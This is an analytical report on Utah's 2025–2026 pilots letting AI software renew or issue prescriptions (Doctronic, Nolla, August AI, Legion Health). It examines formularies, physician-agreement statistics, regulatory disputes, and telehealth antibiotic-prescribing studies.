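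Whether clinicians review every renewal or only a sample would matter to patients, since a sample can miss rare errors. Even with full review, some patients might take the drug before a clinician checks the renewal.

### The formulary

Schedule C lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control, painkillers and vitamins. None is an antibiotic, antiviral or antifungal. The closest entries are chlorhexidine, an antiseptic used for gum disease, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug listed for rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms that the formulary excludes short-course antibiotics. The pilot therefore cannot show directly whether software can prescribe antibiotics safely.

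Phenazopyridine, also on the list, relieves the pain of a urinary tract infection but does not treat the infection. A patient who renews it for new symptoms may feel better while still needing a diagnosis and possibly an antibiotic. The list also includes the cough medicine benzonatate and a combination product for coughs and colds. A renewal of one of these drugs may in effect be a first prescription for a new illness.

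According to the same memorandum, the formulary excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list includes lisinopril, for which the UCSF order required yearly blood tests, and spironolactone, which can also raise potassium. It also includes antidepressants and oral steroids, which the UCSF order excluded. These inclusions weaken the office's argument that a full health record would add little because the drugs that most need one are already excluded, though they don't make every such renewal unsafe.

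Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the formulary before launch, and Doctronic removed several drugs on their advice. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised further concerns, the office proposed in May to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. It proposed tighter rules for other drugs:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the software must ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each renewal. Any "yes" sends the request to a physician. Patients also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician review twice a year after that.
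- For prednisone and similar steroids, the software may not renew short courses by itself. Long-term prednisone users need a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient needs a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days.

These rules are much closer to a conventional refill protocol because they require test results as well as answers to questions. But they leave gaps, such as ticagrelor, another drug that reduces clotting, which is on the formulary but not named in the proposal.

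The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later reported that one drug had been removed from the list, which is consistent with Fierce Healthcare's summer count of 191 drugs. The removed drug was probably flecainide. By November, two drugs had been removed, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), which does not name either.

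### The first five months of data

In May, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. Reviewers considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

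These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them to shares of all requests:

| Software's decision | Reviewer's opinion | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

The first reviewer therefore agreed with the software on about 85% of all requests. Where they disagreed, the software was more often too cautious than too ready to renew. This is the safer error, although a patient who has run out of a drug can also be harmed while waiting for a physician.

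Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The precision of the 91% agreement rate depends on that number. If the data covered 100 requests, the software would have recommended 72 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be about 82% to 96%. With 250 requests, it would be about 86% to 94%.

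The agreement rate rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. A case counted as agreement if either physician considered the renewal appropriate. As a share of all requests, agreement rose from 65.5% to 69.8%, leaving 2.2% in which neither physician supported the renewal on the information available.

Reviewing only the cases where the first reviewer disagreed can raise the agreement rate but cannot lower it. If the first reviewer agrees with a share *a* of the recommendations and the second reviewer approves a share *s* of the rest, the final rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, which is at least *a*. Here *a* is 0.91, so *s* must have been about two-thirds to produce 97%. Nobody reviewed the 91% that the first reviewer had approved a second time. If second reviewers had seen those cases too, had the final say and objected to 6.6% of them,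 the gain would have disappeared.

In its slides, the state makes the stronger claim that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. Testing this properly would require two physicians to judge the same random set of requests without seeing each other's answers or the software's. A second review of only the disputed cases can't provide that comparison because it omits cases where the first reviewer saw no problem.

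Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been honest, but they worked for a company that needs high agreement to reach the next phase. They also relied on information the software had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient didn't know about an abnormal test result, the physician could miss the same problem and record agreement. It is also unclear how carefully reviewers check a recommendation that is usually right.

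The results may also lead Doctronic to change the software. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after reviewers call it overly cautious. Tuning could help the 8.7% of patients who waited unnecessarily for a physician, but the software could also approve requests from some of the 19.3% whom it was right to escalate. The AI office says it is not rushing to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic changes the threshold, the agreement rates from the earlier version will not apply to the new one.

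### What an absence of serious incidents can prove

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its pilot page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where its software and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the possible harm no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office reported that an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

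Even a perfect record in phase one would not rule out a fairly high rate of harm. If 250 cases passed without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is because, if the cases are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)^250, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.2%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit as about 3 divided by *n* after no events in *n* cases.

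A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious events in 10,000 renewals. No evidence suggests that the real rate is that high, but 250 cases are too few to rule it out. If phase two added 1,000 cases without a serious event, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Showing that serious events occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without one.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every serious event. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, but a patient may go to a hospital without telling the company or connecting the problem with the renewal. Because a physician approves every renewal in phase one, a clean record from that phase shows the safety of the software and the physician together, and is much weaker evidence of what would happen once the software sends prescriptions by itself.

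### The earlier study of 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic based its case for the pilot partly on an earlier study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, which it attached to its proposal. Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues compared the software with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the software's performance superior in 36.1% of those cases. Both of Doctronic's founders, Oskowitz and Matt Pavelle, co-authored the study.

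The company released the study in July 2025, and it convinced the founders that their system could handle renewals safely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But the study did not test renewals. A renewal is risky when something has changed unnoticed since the last visit, such as declining kidney function or a new drug from another physician. Diagnosing new complaints well is some evidence of medical knowledge, but it does not show how often the software would miss such a change. The 99.2% therefore does not measure the same thing as the pilot's 91%.

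### The physicians' objections

In a letter of April 20 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment can stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. It also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

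The state refused the next day. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, and that practicing medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes. It invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. It also told the members they could issue such a letter only through a public meeting.

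The board's complaint about being left out is hard to dismiss, because Doctronic's own proposal says the pilot would let the state medical board learn from the experience and promises to share its results with the board. The board's medical argument is too broad as a description of ordinary practice, in which nurses and pharmacists approve many renewals under written protocols, although they can usually see the patient's chart.

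The state's answer is convincing for phase one but does not settle whether physicians should stop approving renewals in advance. Relations between the AI office and the board seem to have improved since then. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board, and in its slides the state asks board members to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

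In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, focused on the later phases. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish safety, and that an evaluation should also check whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or performs worse for disadvantaged groups.

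This objection is more useful than a general claim that medicine requires human judgment, because researchers could test it. They could have independent physicians review the full medical record for a random sample of requests, including those the software approved, and then follow the patients. Such a study would show the software's errors and which of them the company's reviewers missed.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, believes AI can help physicians but should not practice medicine alone. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that any AI tools that do should meet very high standards, and that he doubted they could, according to HealthDay. He was commenting on Utah's acne pilot, announced in October, but his objection also applies to Doctronic's later phases.

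Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, criticized the agreement for leaving Doctronic's accountability unclear if errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. She also warned that a company could substantially change its tool after approval without the same scrutiny. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

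In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the office's description of renewals as "administrative work", and it supports Public Citizen's (2026) objection that a renewal often depends on judgment about an individual patient.

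### The case from access and missed doses

Supporters of the pilot argue that the present system also harms patients. The AI office's memorandum cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable health spending. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from "friction", such as having no refills left or being unable to afford the drug.

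All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large health system in the state, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A renewal within minutes could prevent a gap in treatment for a patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment.

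The national estimates do not show how much of this harm Doctronic could prevent. They include people who stop taking a drug because of side effects, cost or doubts about it, and a faster renewal won't help most of them. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. This rule supports the office's argument that limited information is sometimes acceptable, but it also means that some patients who run out can already get a temporary supply.

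The pilot could measure the benefit by comparing how many days patients go without their drugs under each arrangement. About three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients valued being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages. The state is weighing an uncertain risk against a plausible but unmeasured benefit. Keeping a physician's approval while it gathers evidence makes renewals somewhat slower but gives patients more protection.

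### Position in December 2026

The pilot still appears to be in phase one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, describes a physician approving every recommendation before it reaches the pharmacy. The state does not appear to have announced a move to phase two since then. Either the service had not yet treated 250 patients after about nine months, or the state was not satisfied that it could safely reduce review. Pavelle's remark that repeat use is "off the charts" does not show which explanation is correct, because one patient can account for many renewals.

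The AI office has started an independent evaluation, and in its slides it mentions outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports. No results appear to be public yet. For now, the agreement rates are based on the judgment of the company's own physicians.

It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force. Its 12 months ran from the last signature, on October 24, 2025, not from the January announcement, so it was due to end in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the end, and the office had to decide before the agreement expired. The state does not appear to have announced a decision. HealthDay wrote on November 4 that Utah had "kept the program", but it was describing the state's response to the medical board and did not mention an extension. A full extension would run to October 2027, almost four months after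 Utah's AI law is due to expire. Without an extension, Doctronic would have lost the state's promise not to enforce its licensing rules against the renewals.

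## Utah's later pilots: acne prescriptions, psychiatric drugs and a second renewal service

After its agreement with Doctronic, Utah approved three more services in which software handles prescriptions. August AI and Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, plan to renew prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. Nolla Health's app goes further by issuing first prescriptions for acne. Its software diagnoses the condition, judges how severe it is and chooses a drug. *Meet Your New AI Doctor* (The Gold Report, 2026) reports that the state signed its agreement with Nolla on September 22, 2026. The service opened to patients on October 5.

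### How Nolla's app prescribes

Nolla's patients must be adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. They pay $4.99 a month and fill in a medical questionnaire, which takes 10 to 15 minutes according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. They then photograph their faces from five angles. The software rates how oily the skin is and scores the acne from clear to severe. It uses the score and the patient's medical history to pick a treatment from a list of eight topical drugs, then sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Patients answer follow-up questions every week, and one of Nolla's clinicians takes over if the treatment isn't working, as the company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, explained in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

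The severity score also determines whom the app may treat. It uses the Investigator Global Assessment, a common scale for grading acne from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). The app may not prescribe for anyone who scores above 3.5 or has nodulocystic acne, which causes deep lumps that can leave scars. Doctors normally give whole grades, so the cutoff falls between moderate and severe. If the software scores a severe case at 3.4, the patient gets a cream when she may need stronger treatment to prevent scarring, while a moderate case scored at 3.6 leads to an unnecessary doctor's visit.

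The other exclusions are hard stops, fixed rules that block a prescription whatever else the software concludes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment and any known reason to avoid the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds a weakened immune system. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that the software also refers a patient to a physician when its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment.

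A hard stop works only if the software has the right facts, so it would miss a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant. Referring low-confidence cases doesn't catch errors the software makes with high confidence, such as mistaking rosacea, another facial condition that can cause red bumps, for acne. Nolla's patients, unlike those renewing a drug, may have no earlier diagnosis, so once physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, a mistaken one can go straight to the pharmacy.

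### Antibiotics for acne

Bacteria on the skin contribute to acne, and oral antibiotics are a standard treatment for more severe cases. Nevada Medicaid's *Acne Agents* (2022) lists them alongside creams, hormonal drugs and isotretinoin, an oral drug that can cause severe birth defects. Patients often take an antibiotic such as doxycycline for several months. Oral antibiotics also reach bacteria elsewhere in the body, including the gut, and favor resistant ones there. Doxycycline can irritate the esophagus and make skin burn more easily in the sun, and doctors generally avoid it in pregnancy.

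Nolla's software is not allowed to prescribe any oral drug, so it never has to assess these risks. Fadul told KSL that patients who need an oral drug go to his clinical team.

However, the app can start patients on an antibiotic, clindamycin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists it among the permitted topical drugs, along with azelaic acid and tretinoin, a relative of vitamin A that helps unclog pores. The body absorbs much less clindamycin from a gel than from a capsule, but the gel can still favor resistant bacteria on the skin. Doctors therefore usually combine it with benzoyl peroxide, an antiseptic that makes resistance less likely.

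The safeguards that the office lists for Nolla protect the individual patient. They include no rule specific to antibiotics, such as a time limit or a requirement to add benzoyl peroxide, although Nolla's own treatment rules may contain one. Physician review might not fill this gap, because a reviewer who considers clindamycin reasonable for the patient will record agreement, and the agreement rate will not reflect the risk to other people. The state could monitor that risk by asking how many patients receive clindamycin, for how long, and whether they also use benzoyl peroxide.

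The pilot will provide little evidence about antibiotics for sore throats or coughs, because in those cases the prescriber must judge whether the patient has a bacterial infection.

Holland & Knight explains that the agreement also covers compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes to order. The FDA does not check the safety or effectiveness of these drugs before pharmacies sell them. They cost patients about $50 a month, ten times the price of the app. If Nolla earns money on them, it has a financial reason to prescribe them when a cheaper product would do. The share of patients who receive a compounded drug, and the share who receive no prescription, would help the state judge whether this is happening.

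### When physicians stop approving each prescription

Two Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions directly and physicians review all of them afterward. After that, physicians review a sample of at least 10%.

News reports disagree about the review schedule and the size of the middle group. KDXU reports daily reviews after prescriptions are issued and weekly samples later, while HealthDay reports weekly reviews and monthly samples. The state, which is a party to the agreement, gives the same schedule as HealthDay. KSL puts the middle group at about 500 patients, but that is probably the total for the first two groups.

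Nolla's software can advance only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, it misses no hard stops, and the state approves the change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the software must achieve these results "across hundreds of cases". The first 100 patients could provide that many only through repeat prescriptions, so it is unclear how many cases Nolla needs.

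Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. Any of these immediately stops the software from prescribing by itself and restores physician review of every case. This rule is a strong safeguard against problems that Nolla learns about, but a patient who stops using an irritating cream may never report it.

The same office tells the public that when AI helps with a diagnosis, a clinician reviews its work "before it changes anyone's care". For Nolla, this stops being true after the first group of patients unless the state keeps the initial arrangement.

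### How much 95% agreement proves

Suppose physicians agree with the software in 95 of the first 100 cases. The true agreement rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of similar cases, could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of exactly *k* agreements in 100 independent cases is C(100, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 100. If the true rate were 88.7%, the lower limit before rounding, the chance of 95 or more agreements would be only about 2.5%. If it were 98.4%, the upper limit, the chance of 95 or fewer would be similarly small. Rates between these limits are all reasonably compatible with the result.

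The same formula gives the chance that software with a given true agreement rate would pass. Software with a true rate of 90% would reach 95 agreements about 6% of the time, and software with a rate of 92% would do so about 18% of the time. Software with a rate of 97% would still fail about 8% of the time. The test would therefore usually stop software that is much worse than the standard, but it cannot reliably distinguish software slightly above 95% from software slightly below.

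The result also depends on how the state counts cases in which the two physicians disagree. If each physician independently agreed with the software 97% of the time, both would agree in about 94% of cases and at least one would agree in 99.9%. The software would therefore usually fall short if both physicians had to agree, and almost always pass if one were enough. Doctronic's final rate counted agreement from either of two physicians.

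In the 95% figure, a disagreement about the strength of a cream counts as much as a mistaken diagnosis. The ban on missed hard stops helps, but its value depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the software stopped all 10, it could still miss up to about 26% of future patients like them, at the 95% confidence level. Testing the rules on several hundred invented patients who each meet an exclusion would measure the miss rate better without putting anyone at risk. The state plans for outside auditors to stress-test the software's rules.

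Nolla claims that in its own tests the software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If the 96% figure came from that many cases, its random error would be small. But the tests may have used clearer photographs or simpler cases than the app will receive from the public. Doctors may also have been more likely to agree if they saw the software's answer first.

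### The case for letting Nolla's software prescribe alone

The risk to each patient is probably low. HealthDay reports that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, describes redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects, and that patients can already buy some of the drugs without a prescription. Most of these side effects go away when the patient stops using the cream. A wrong diagnosis is more serious because it can delay the right treatment.

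The company also argues that patients can't easily get care. According to KDXU, it estimates that 100,000 Utahns have active acne, that only about 10% of them ever see a dermatologist, and that the average wait is 61 days. It counts 11 counties with no dermatologist. These figures come from the company that sells the service. Many people with acne need only a family doctor or a drugstore product.

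A stronger objection is that Nolla already had a faster service that included clinicians. When it entered the United States, Nolla Health (2025) advertised treatment plans that clinicians reviewed without a live appointment, in more than 40 states. It also claimed that its earlier service in Norway had cut clinician time per patient to a tenth. The pilot should be compared with that kind of service, in which a clinician spends a short time approving each plan. Removing the approval would save some money and perhaps some hours of waiting, but the clinician-reviewed service would already have eliminated most of the 61-day wait.

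The saving to patients is also less clear than the $4.99 fee suggests. A dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300. A patient who pays for the app and a compounded drug spends about $55 a month, or $330 in six months. The price of a visit does not include the drug, but a patient who sees a dermatologist once and then uses a cheap generic cream could still pay less.

### August AI's renewals

August AI's service resembles Doctronic's but addresses some of its weaknesses. Both services verify the patient's identity, check prescription records in Surescripts and screen for drug interactions. August AI's also looks for gaps in treatment and signs that the patient may be suicidal, according to Holland & Knight. A patient who has not collected a drug for months may have stopped taking it, and restarting some drugs at the full dose can be dangerous. The limits on supply and dose are the same as Doctronic's,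 and patients must be stable adults.

Fox 13, a Salt Lake City television station, reports that the company's initial formulary has about 148 drugs and that it plans to start with the lower-risk ones. This makes sense because a single agreement rate for the whole list could hide poor performance on a few dangerous drugs. If 90% of requests were for low-risk drugs, and physicians agreed with the AI on 99% of those but only 60% of the rest, the overall agreement rate would still be about 95%.

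State officials also promised evaluation by an outside organization and better links with electronic health records. Those records could provide the laboratory results that Doctronic's software lacks. The benefit will depend on how many patients have records the software can read.

At first, licensed prescribers will approve each August AI renewal before it takes effect. Regulators must agree in writing before the company reduces that oversight. The company must also notify the state before it begins. It does not appear to have published any results.

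### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Legion's agreement covers a narrower group of drugs, mainly antidepressants such as Prozac, Zoloft and Wellbutrin. The software may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, which are sedatives that can cause dependence. The patient must be stable on the current drug. A recent dose change or psychiatric hospital stay rules out an automated renewal, and the patient must see a clinician after a set period or number of renewals, according to Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate*.

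The software must hand the request to a clinician if it finds suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and poor judgment, and antidepressants can trigger it in people with bipolar disorder. The clinician has to respond quickly, because suddenly stopping an antidepressant can cause withdrawal symptoms or a return of the illness.

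The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to review Legion's first 250 requests before prescriptions are issued, with more than 98% agreement between the physician and the software. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians review after prescriptions are issued, and agreement must exceed 99%. Legion may then switch to physician review of a random monthly sample. The table compares these tests with Nolla's, assuming one prescription for each Nolla patient. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for agreement if the software only just passes.

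| Test | Cases | Most disagreements allowed | Plausible true agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, review before issue | 100 | 5 | 89% to 98% |
| Nolla, review after issue | 400 | 20 | 92% to 97% |
| Legion, review before issue | 250 | 4 | 96% to 99.6% |
| Legion, review after issue | 1,000 | 9 | 98.3% to 99.6% |

Legion's standard is much harder to meet than Nolla's. TechTarget reported that physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals initially agreed with 91% of them, a rate that would fail Legion's standard. Nolla's lower standard is defensible if most disagreements are about which mild cream to use, but it is harder to justify for the diagnosis.

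Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, doubts that Legion's service will do much to improve access to care. The state estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, but patients qualify for the service only if they are already stable and under a clinician's care. The service could still help indirectly if it frees psychiatrists to see new patients, so the state should measure whether they do.

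Kious also objects that the software relies on what patients report about themselves. Patients may not recognize a side effect, or may give the answers that will get them the drug. Someone who fears losing an antidepressant, for example, has a reason to deny suicidal thoughts. Patients can mislead a human clinician too, but the clinician may notice something in their manner or know their history. Physicians who read only the chatbot's transcript lack this information, so even 99% agreement with the software would not show that it detects patients at risk. Testing that would require following up with patients, including those the software approved.

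There are no results yet. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported on December 2 that Legion still planned to begin its pilot this year, although Fox News described the renewals as already starting.

### What Utah changed after the dispute over Doctronic

The state's medical board learned of Doctronic's agreement only after it was made, but now has a working group that comments on proposals before approval. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before its pilot was approved, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This gives Nolla's agreement rate some independence from the company, though how much depends on whether the physician can examine any case and overrule the company's reviewers.

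The board still has no veto over pilots. Bill Hamilton, a physician on the board, told Fox 13 that the working group's involvement was not a blanket approval of AI pilots.

Utah also amended Doctronic's agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move beyond advance review. This requirement may help explain why the pilot has stayed in its first phase for so long. The state removed two drugs from the formulary, flecainide and butalbital. Butalbital is a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache medicines.

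Before treating anyone, companies must now either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI decisions or set aside their own money for claims. They also may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm in their terms of service, as Doctronic had done.

The office says its agreements ensure a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to achieve, because each escalation uses the time of a clinician the company pays. Regulators could watch for a falling escalation rate after physicians stop reviewing every case, and check a random sample of requests the software did not escalate.

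The state has also recruited outside evaluators, including Vega Health, the Coalition for Health AI and Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center. Mark Sendak, Vega's chief executive, said the evaluators would assess a product's expected benefit, how it could fail and what evidence could change the decision to approve it. The state will still make the final decision. The AI office describes this vetting as a requirement for new proposals, so it is not evidence that outside evaluators tested Nolla's app before launch.

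Utah signed framework agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health at the same time. The agreements set common terms for data privacy and AI management. Individual departments can then propose pilots, each of which still needs state approval. A pilot inside a health system could give software access to the patient's full chart and let researchers see later hospital visits. Jim Hotaling, University of Utah Health's chief innovation officer, gave Fox 13 an example of software that supports a physician. An AI tool found a note in a young patient's long record about the sudden cardiac deaths of three male relatives before age 40. Hotaling confirmed the history with the patient, who was then treated for a potentially lethal heart-rhythm problem.

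## Antibiotics prescribed by online doctors

Outside Utah's pilots, the closest evidence on antibiotic requests comes from telehealth, in which clinicians treat patients by video, phone or written message. Many of these visits take less than ten minutes, and some consist mainly of a questionnaire that a clinician reads afterward. A clinician still decides on each prescription before it is issued, so this evidence shows what happens when review is brief or lacks an examination. We can only infer from it what would happen without a clinician.

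### Children's respiratory infections

Kristin Ray, a pediatrician at UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, led a large study of the subject in 2019. Her team compared children's visits for respiratory infections at primary care practices, at urgent care centers and with a direct-to-consumer telemedicine company, which offers remote visits with clinicians outside the child's usual practice. The team used a national insurer's claims from 2015 and 2016 and matched the visits on age, region, diagnosis and other characteristics. The matched data covered 4,604 telemedicine visits, 38,408 urgent care visits and 485,201 primary care visits. CIDRAP News' *Study finds high rate of antibiotic prescribing in kids' telemedicine visits* gives the results:

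| Outcome | Direct-to-consumer telemedicine | Urgent care | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child received an antibiotic | 52% | 42% | 31% |
| Treatment followed guidelines | 59% | 67% | 78% |
| Child with a viral diagnosis received an antibiotic | 56% | 34% | 20% |

The last row is the clearest sign of unnecessary prescribing, because these doctors recorded a viral illness but still prescribed an antibiotic. Ray's team suggested that doctors did this "just to be safe". A doctor on a video call can't look into a child's ear or swab their throat, and the company's doctors had no medical records and perhaps no pediatric training. But the claims did not show how ill the children were or what their parents expected. They also came from only one insurer and one telemedicine company.

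The gap was much smaller or absent in adults. Ray's team had found similar prescribing rates in all three settings among adults in the same database. I.M. Matters (2015), an American College of Physicians newsletter, reported that doctors at the telemedicine company Teladoc prescribed antibiotics in 58% of adult visits for respiratory infections, in a comparison with physician offices in California. CIDRAP News gives the office rate as 55%. Adults can describe their symptoms, so the missing examination may matter less for them.

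A later study separated the effect of the video call from that of the company providing it. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared about 14,000 remote visits provided by children's own practices with a similar number provided by commercial companies, all in 2022. Neither group of doctors could examine the child in person, but 37.2% of the companies' visits led to an antibiotic, compared with 28.9% of the practices' visits.

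The companies' doctors were more likely to diagnose a bacterial illness for which antibiotics may be appropriate (28.4% of visits, compared with 19.0%). After making a diagnosis, both groups departed from guidelines in about 20% of visits. An audit that compared each drug with the recorded diagnosis would therefore have rated the two kinds of service the same. A physician who checks software's prescription against software's diagnosis could likewise miss overprescribing. However, the companies may have seen sicker children, since Wittman and colleagues matched patients on age, health and location but not on severity of illness. More of the companies' patients also needed another visit within two days (8.0%, compared with 5.0%).

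The newest comparison, *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (Ray, Wittman and colleagues, 2026), covered 449,630 children's visits to 694 primary care practices in 2023, of which 11,482 were remote. After weighting the two groups to make them comparable, Ray and colleagues found that doctors prescribed antibiotics in 34.6% of remote visits and 46.8% of in-person visits (95% confidence interval for the difference: 5 to 19 percentage points). They think it helps that primary care doctors know the child and can arrange an in-person examination, so they have less reason to prescribe just in case.

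The remote visits may have missed some problems. Within two weeks, 14.5% of the children seen remotely had another primary care visit, compared with 8.6% of those seen in person. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but its confidence interval ran from about zero to 11.8 points, so the data are compatible with many more repeat visits after remote care. The records also left out visits to emergency departments and urgent care. Only 11.0% of remote visits led to a diagnosis of ear infection, compared with 26.3% of in-person visits, which could mean that parents and clinics sent children with earaches to the office.

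### Sinusitis diagnoses in adults

Doctors at Cleveland Clinic prescribed antibiotics in 58% of virtual urgent care visits for respiratory infections and 43% of in-person visits, according to I.M. Matters' *Antibiotics more frequently prescribed in virtual versus in-person urgent care visits* (2024). Kathryn Martinez and her colleagues at the clinic analyzed 19,003 virtual visits and 69,189 in-person visits from 2018 to 2022. The 39 physicians who worked in both settings were also more likely to prescribe online, so the type of doctor does not explain the gap.

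Most of the gap came from sinusitis, which doctors diagnosed in 36% of virtual visits but only 14% of in-person visits. They gave antibiotics to more than 90% of sinusitis patients in both settings. The virtual prescribing rate for other diagnoses works out to about 39%. If the virtual doctors had diagnosed sinusitis in 14% of visits and otherwise prescribed as they did, their overall rate would have been about 47% (0.14 × 0.91 + 0.86 × 0.39), removing about three-quarters of the 15-point gap.

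Doctors diagnose sinusitis largely from what the patient tells them, so the diagnosis is easy to make remotely and hard to disprove. Patients who believe they have sinusitis may also prefer a virtual visit. Martinez's team could not tell which explanation was right, or which prescriptions were appropriate.

### Ratings, time and commercial incentives

Patients tend to rate doctors more highly when the doctor prescribes an antibiotic. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) covers 8,437 visits with 85 physicians on one direct-to-consumer platform. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 66% of the visits ended with an antibiotic, 15% with another drug and 18% with no prescription. According to Healthcare Dive, 91% of patients prescribed an antibiotic gave the highest rating, compared with 86% of those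 prescribed another drug and 72% of those prescribed nothing.

If the prescriptions themselves caused these differences, a physician who switched a third of all patients from an antibiotic to no prescription would lose about six percentage points in top ratings. Switching those patients to another drug, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, would reduce top ratings by less than two points.

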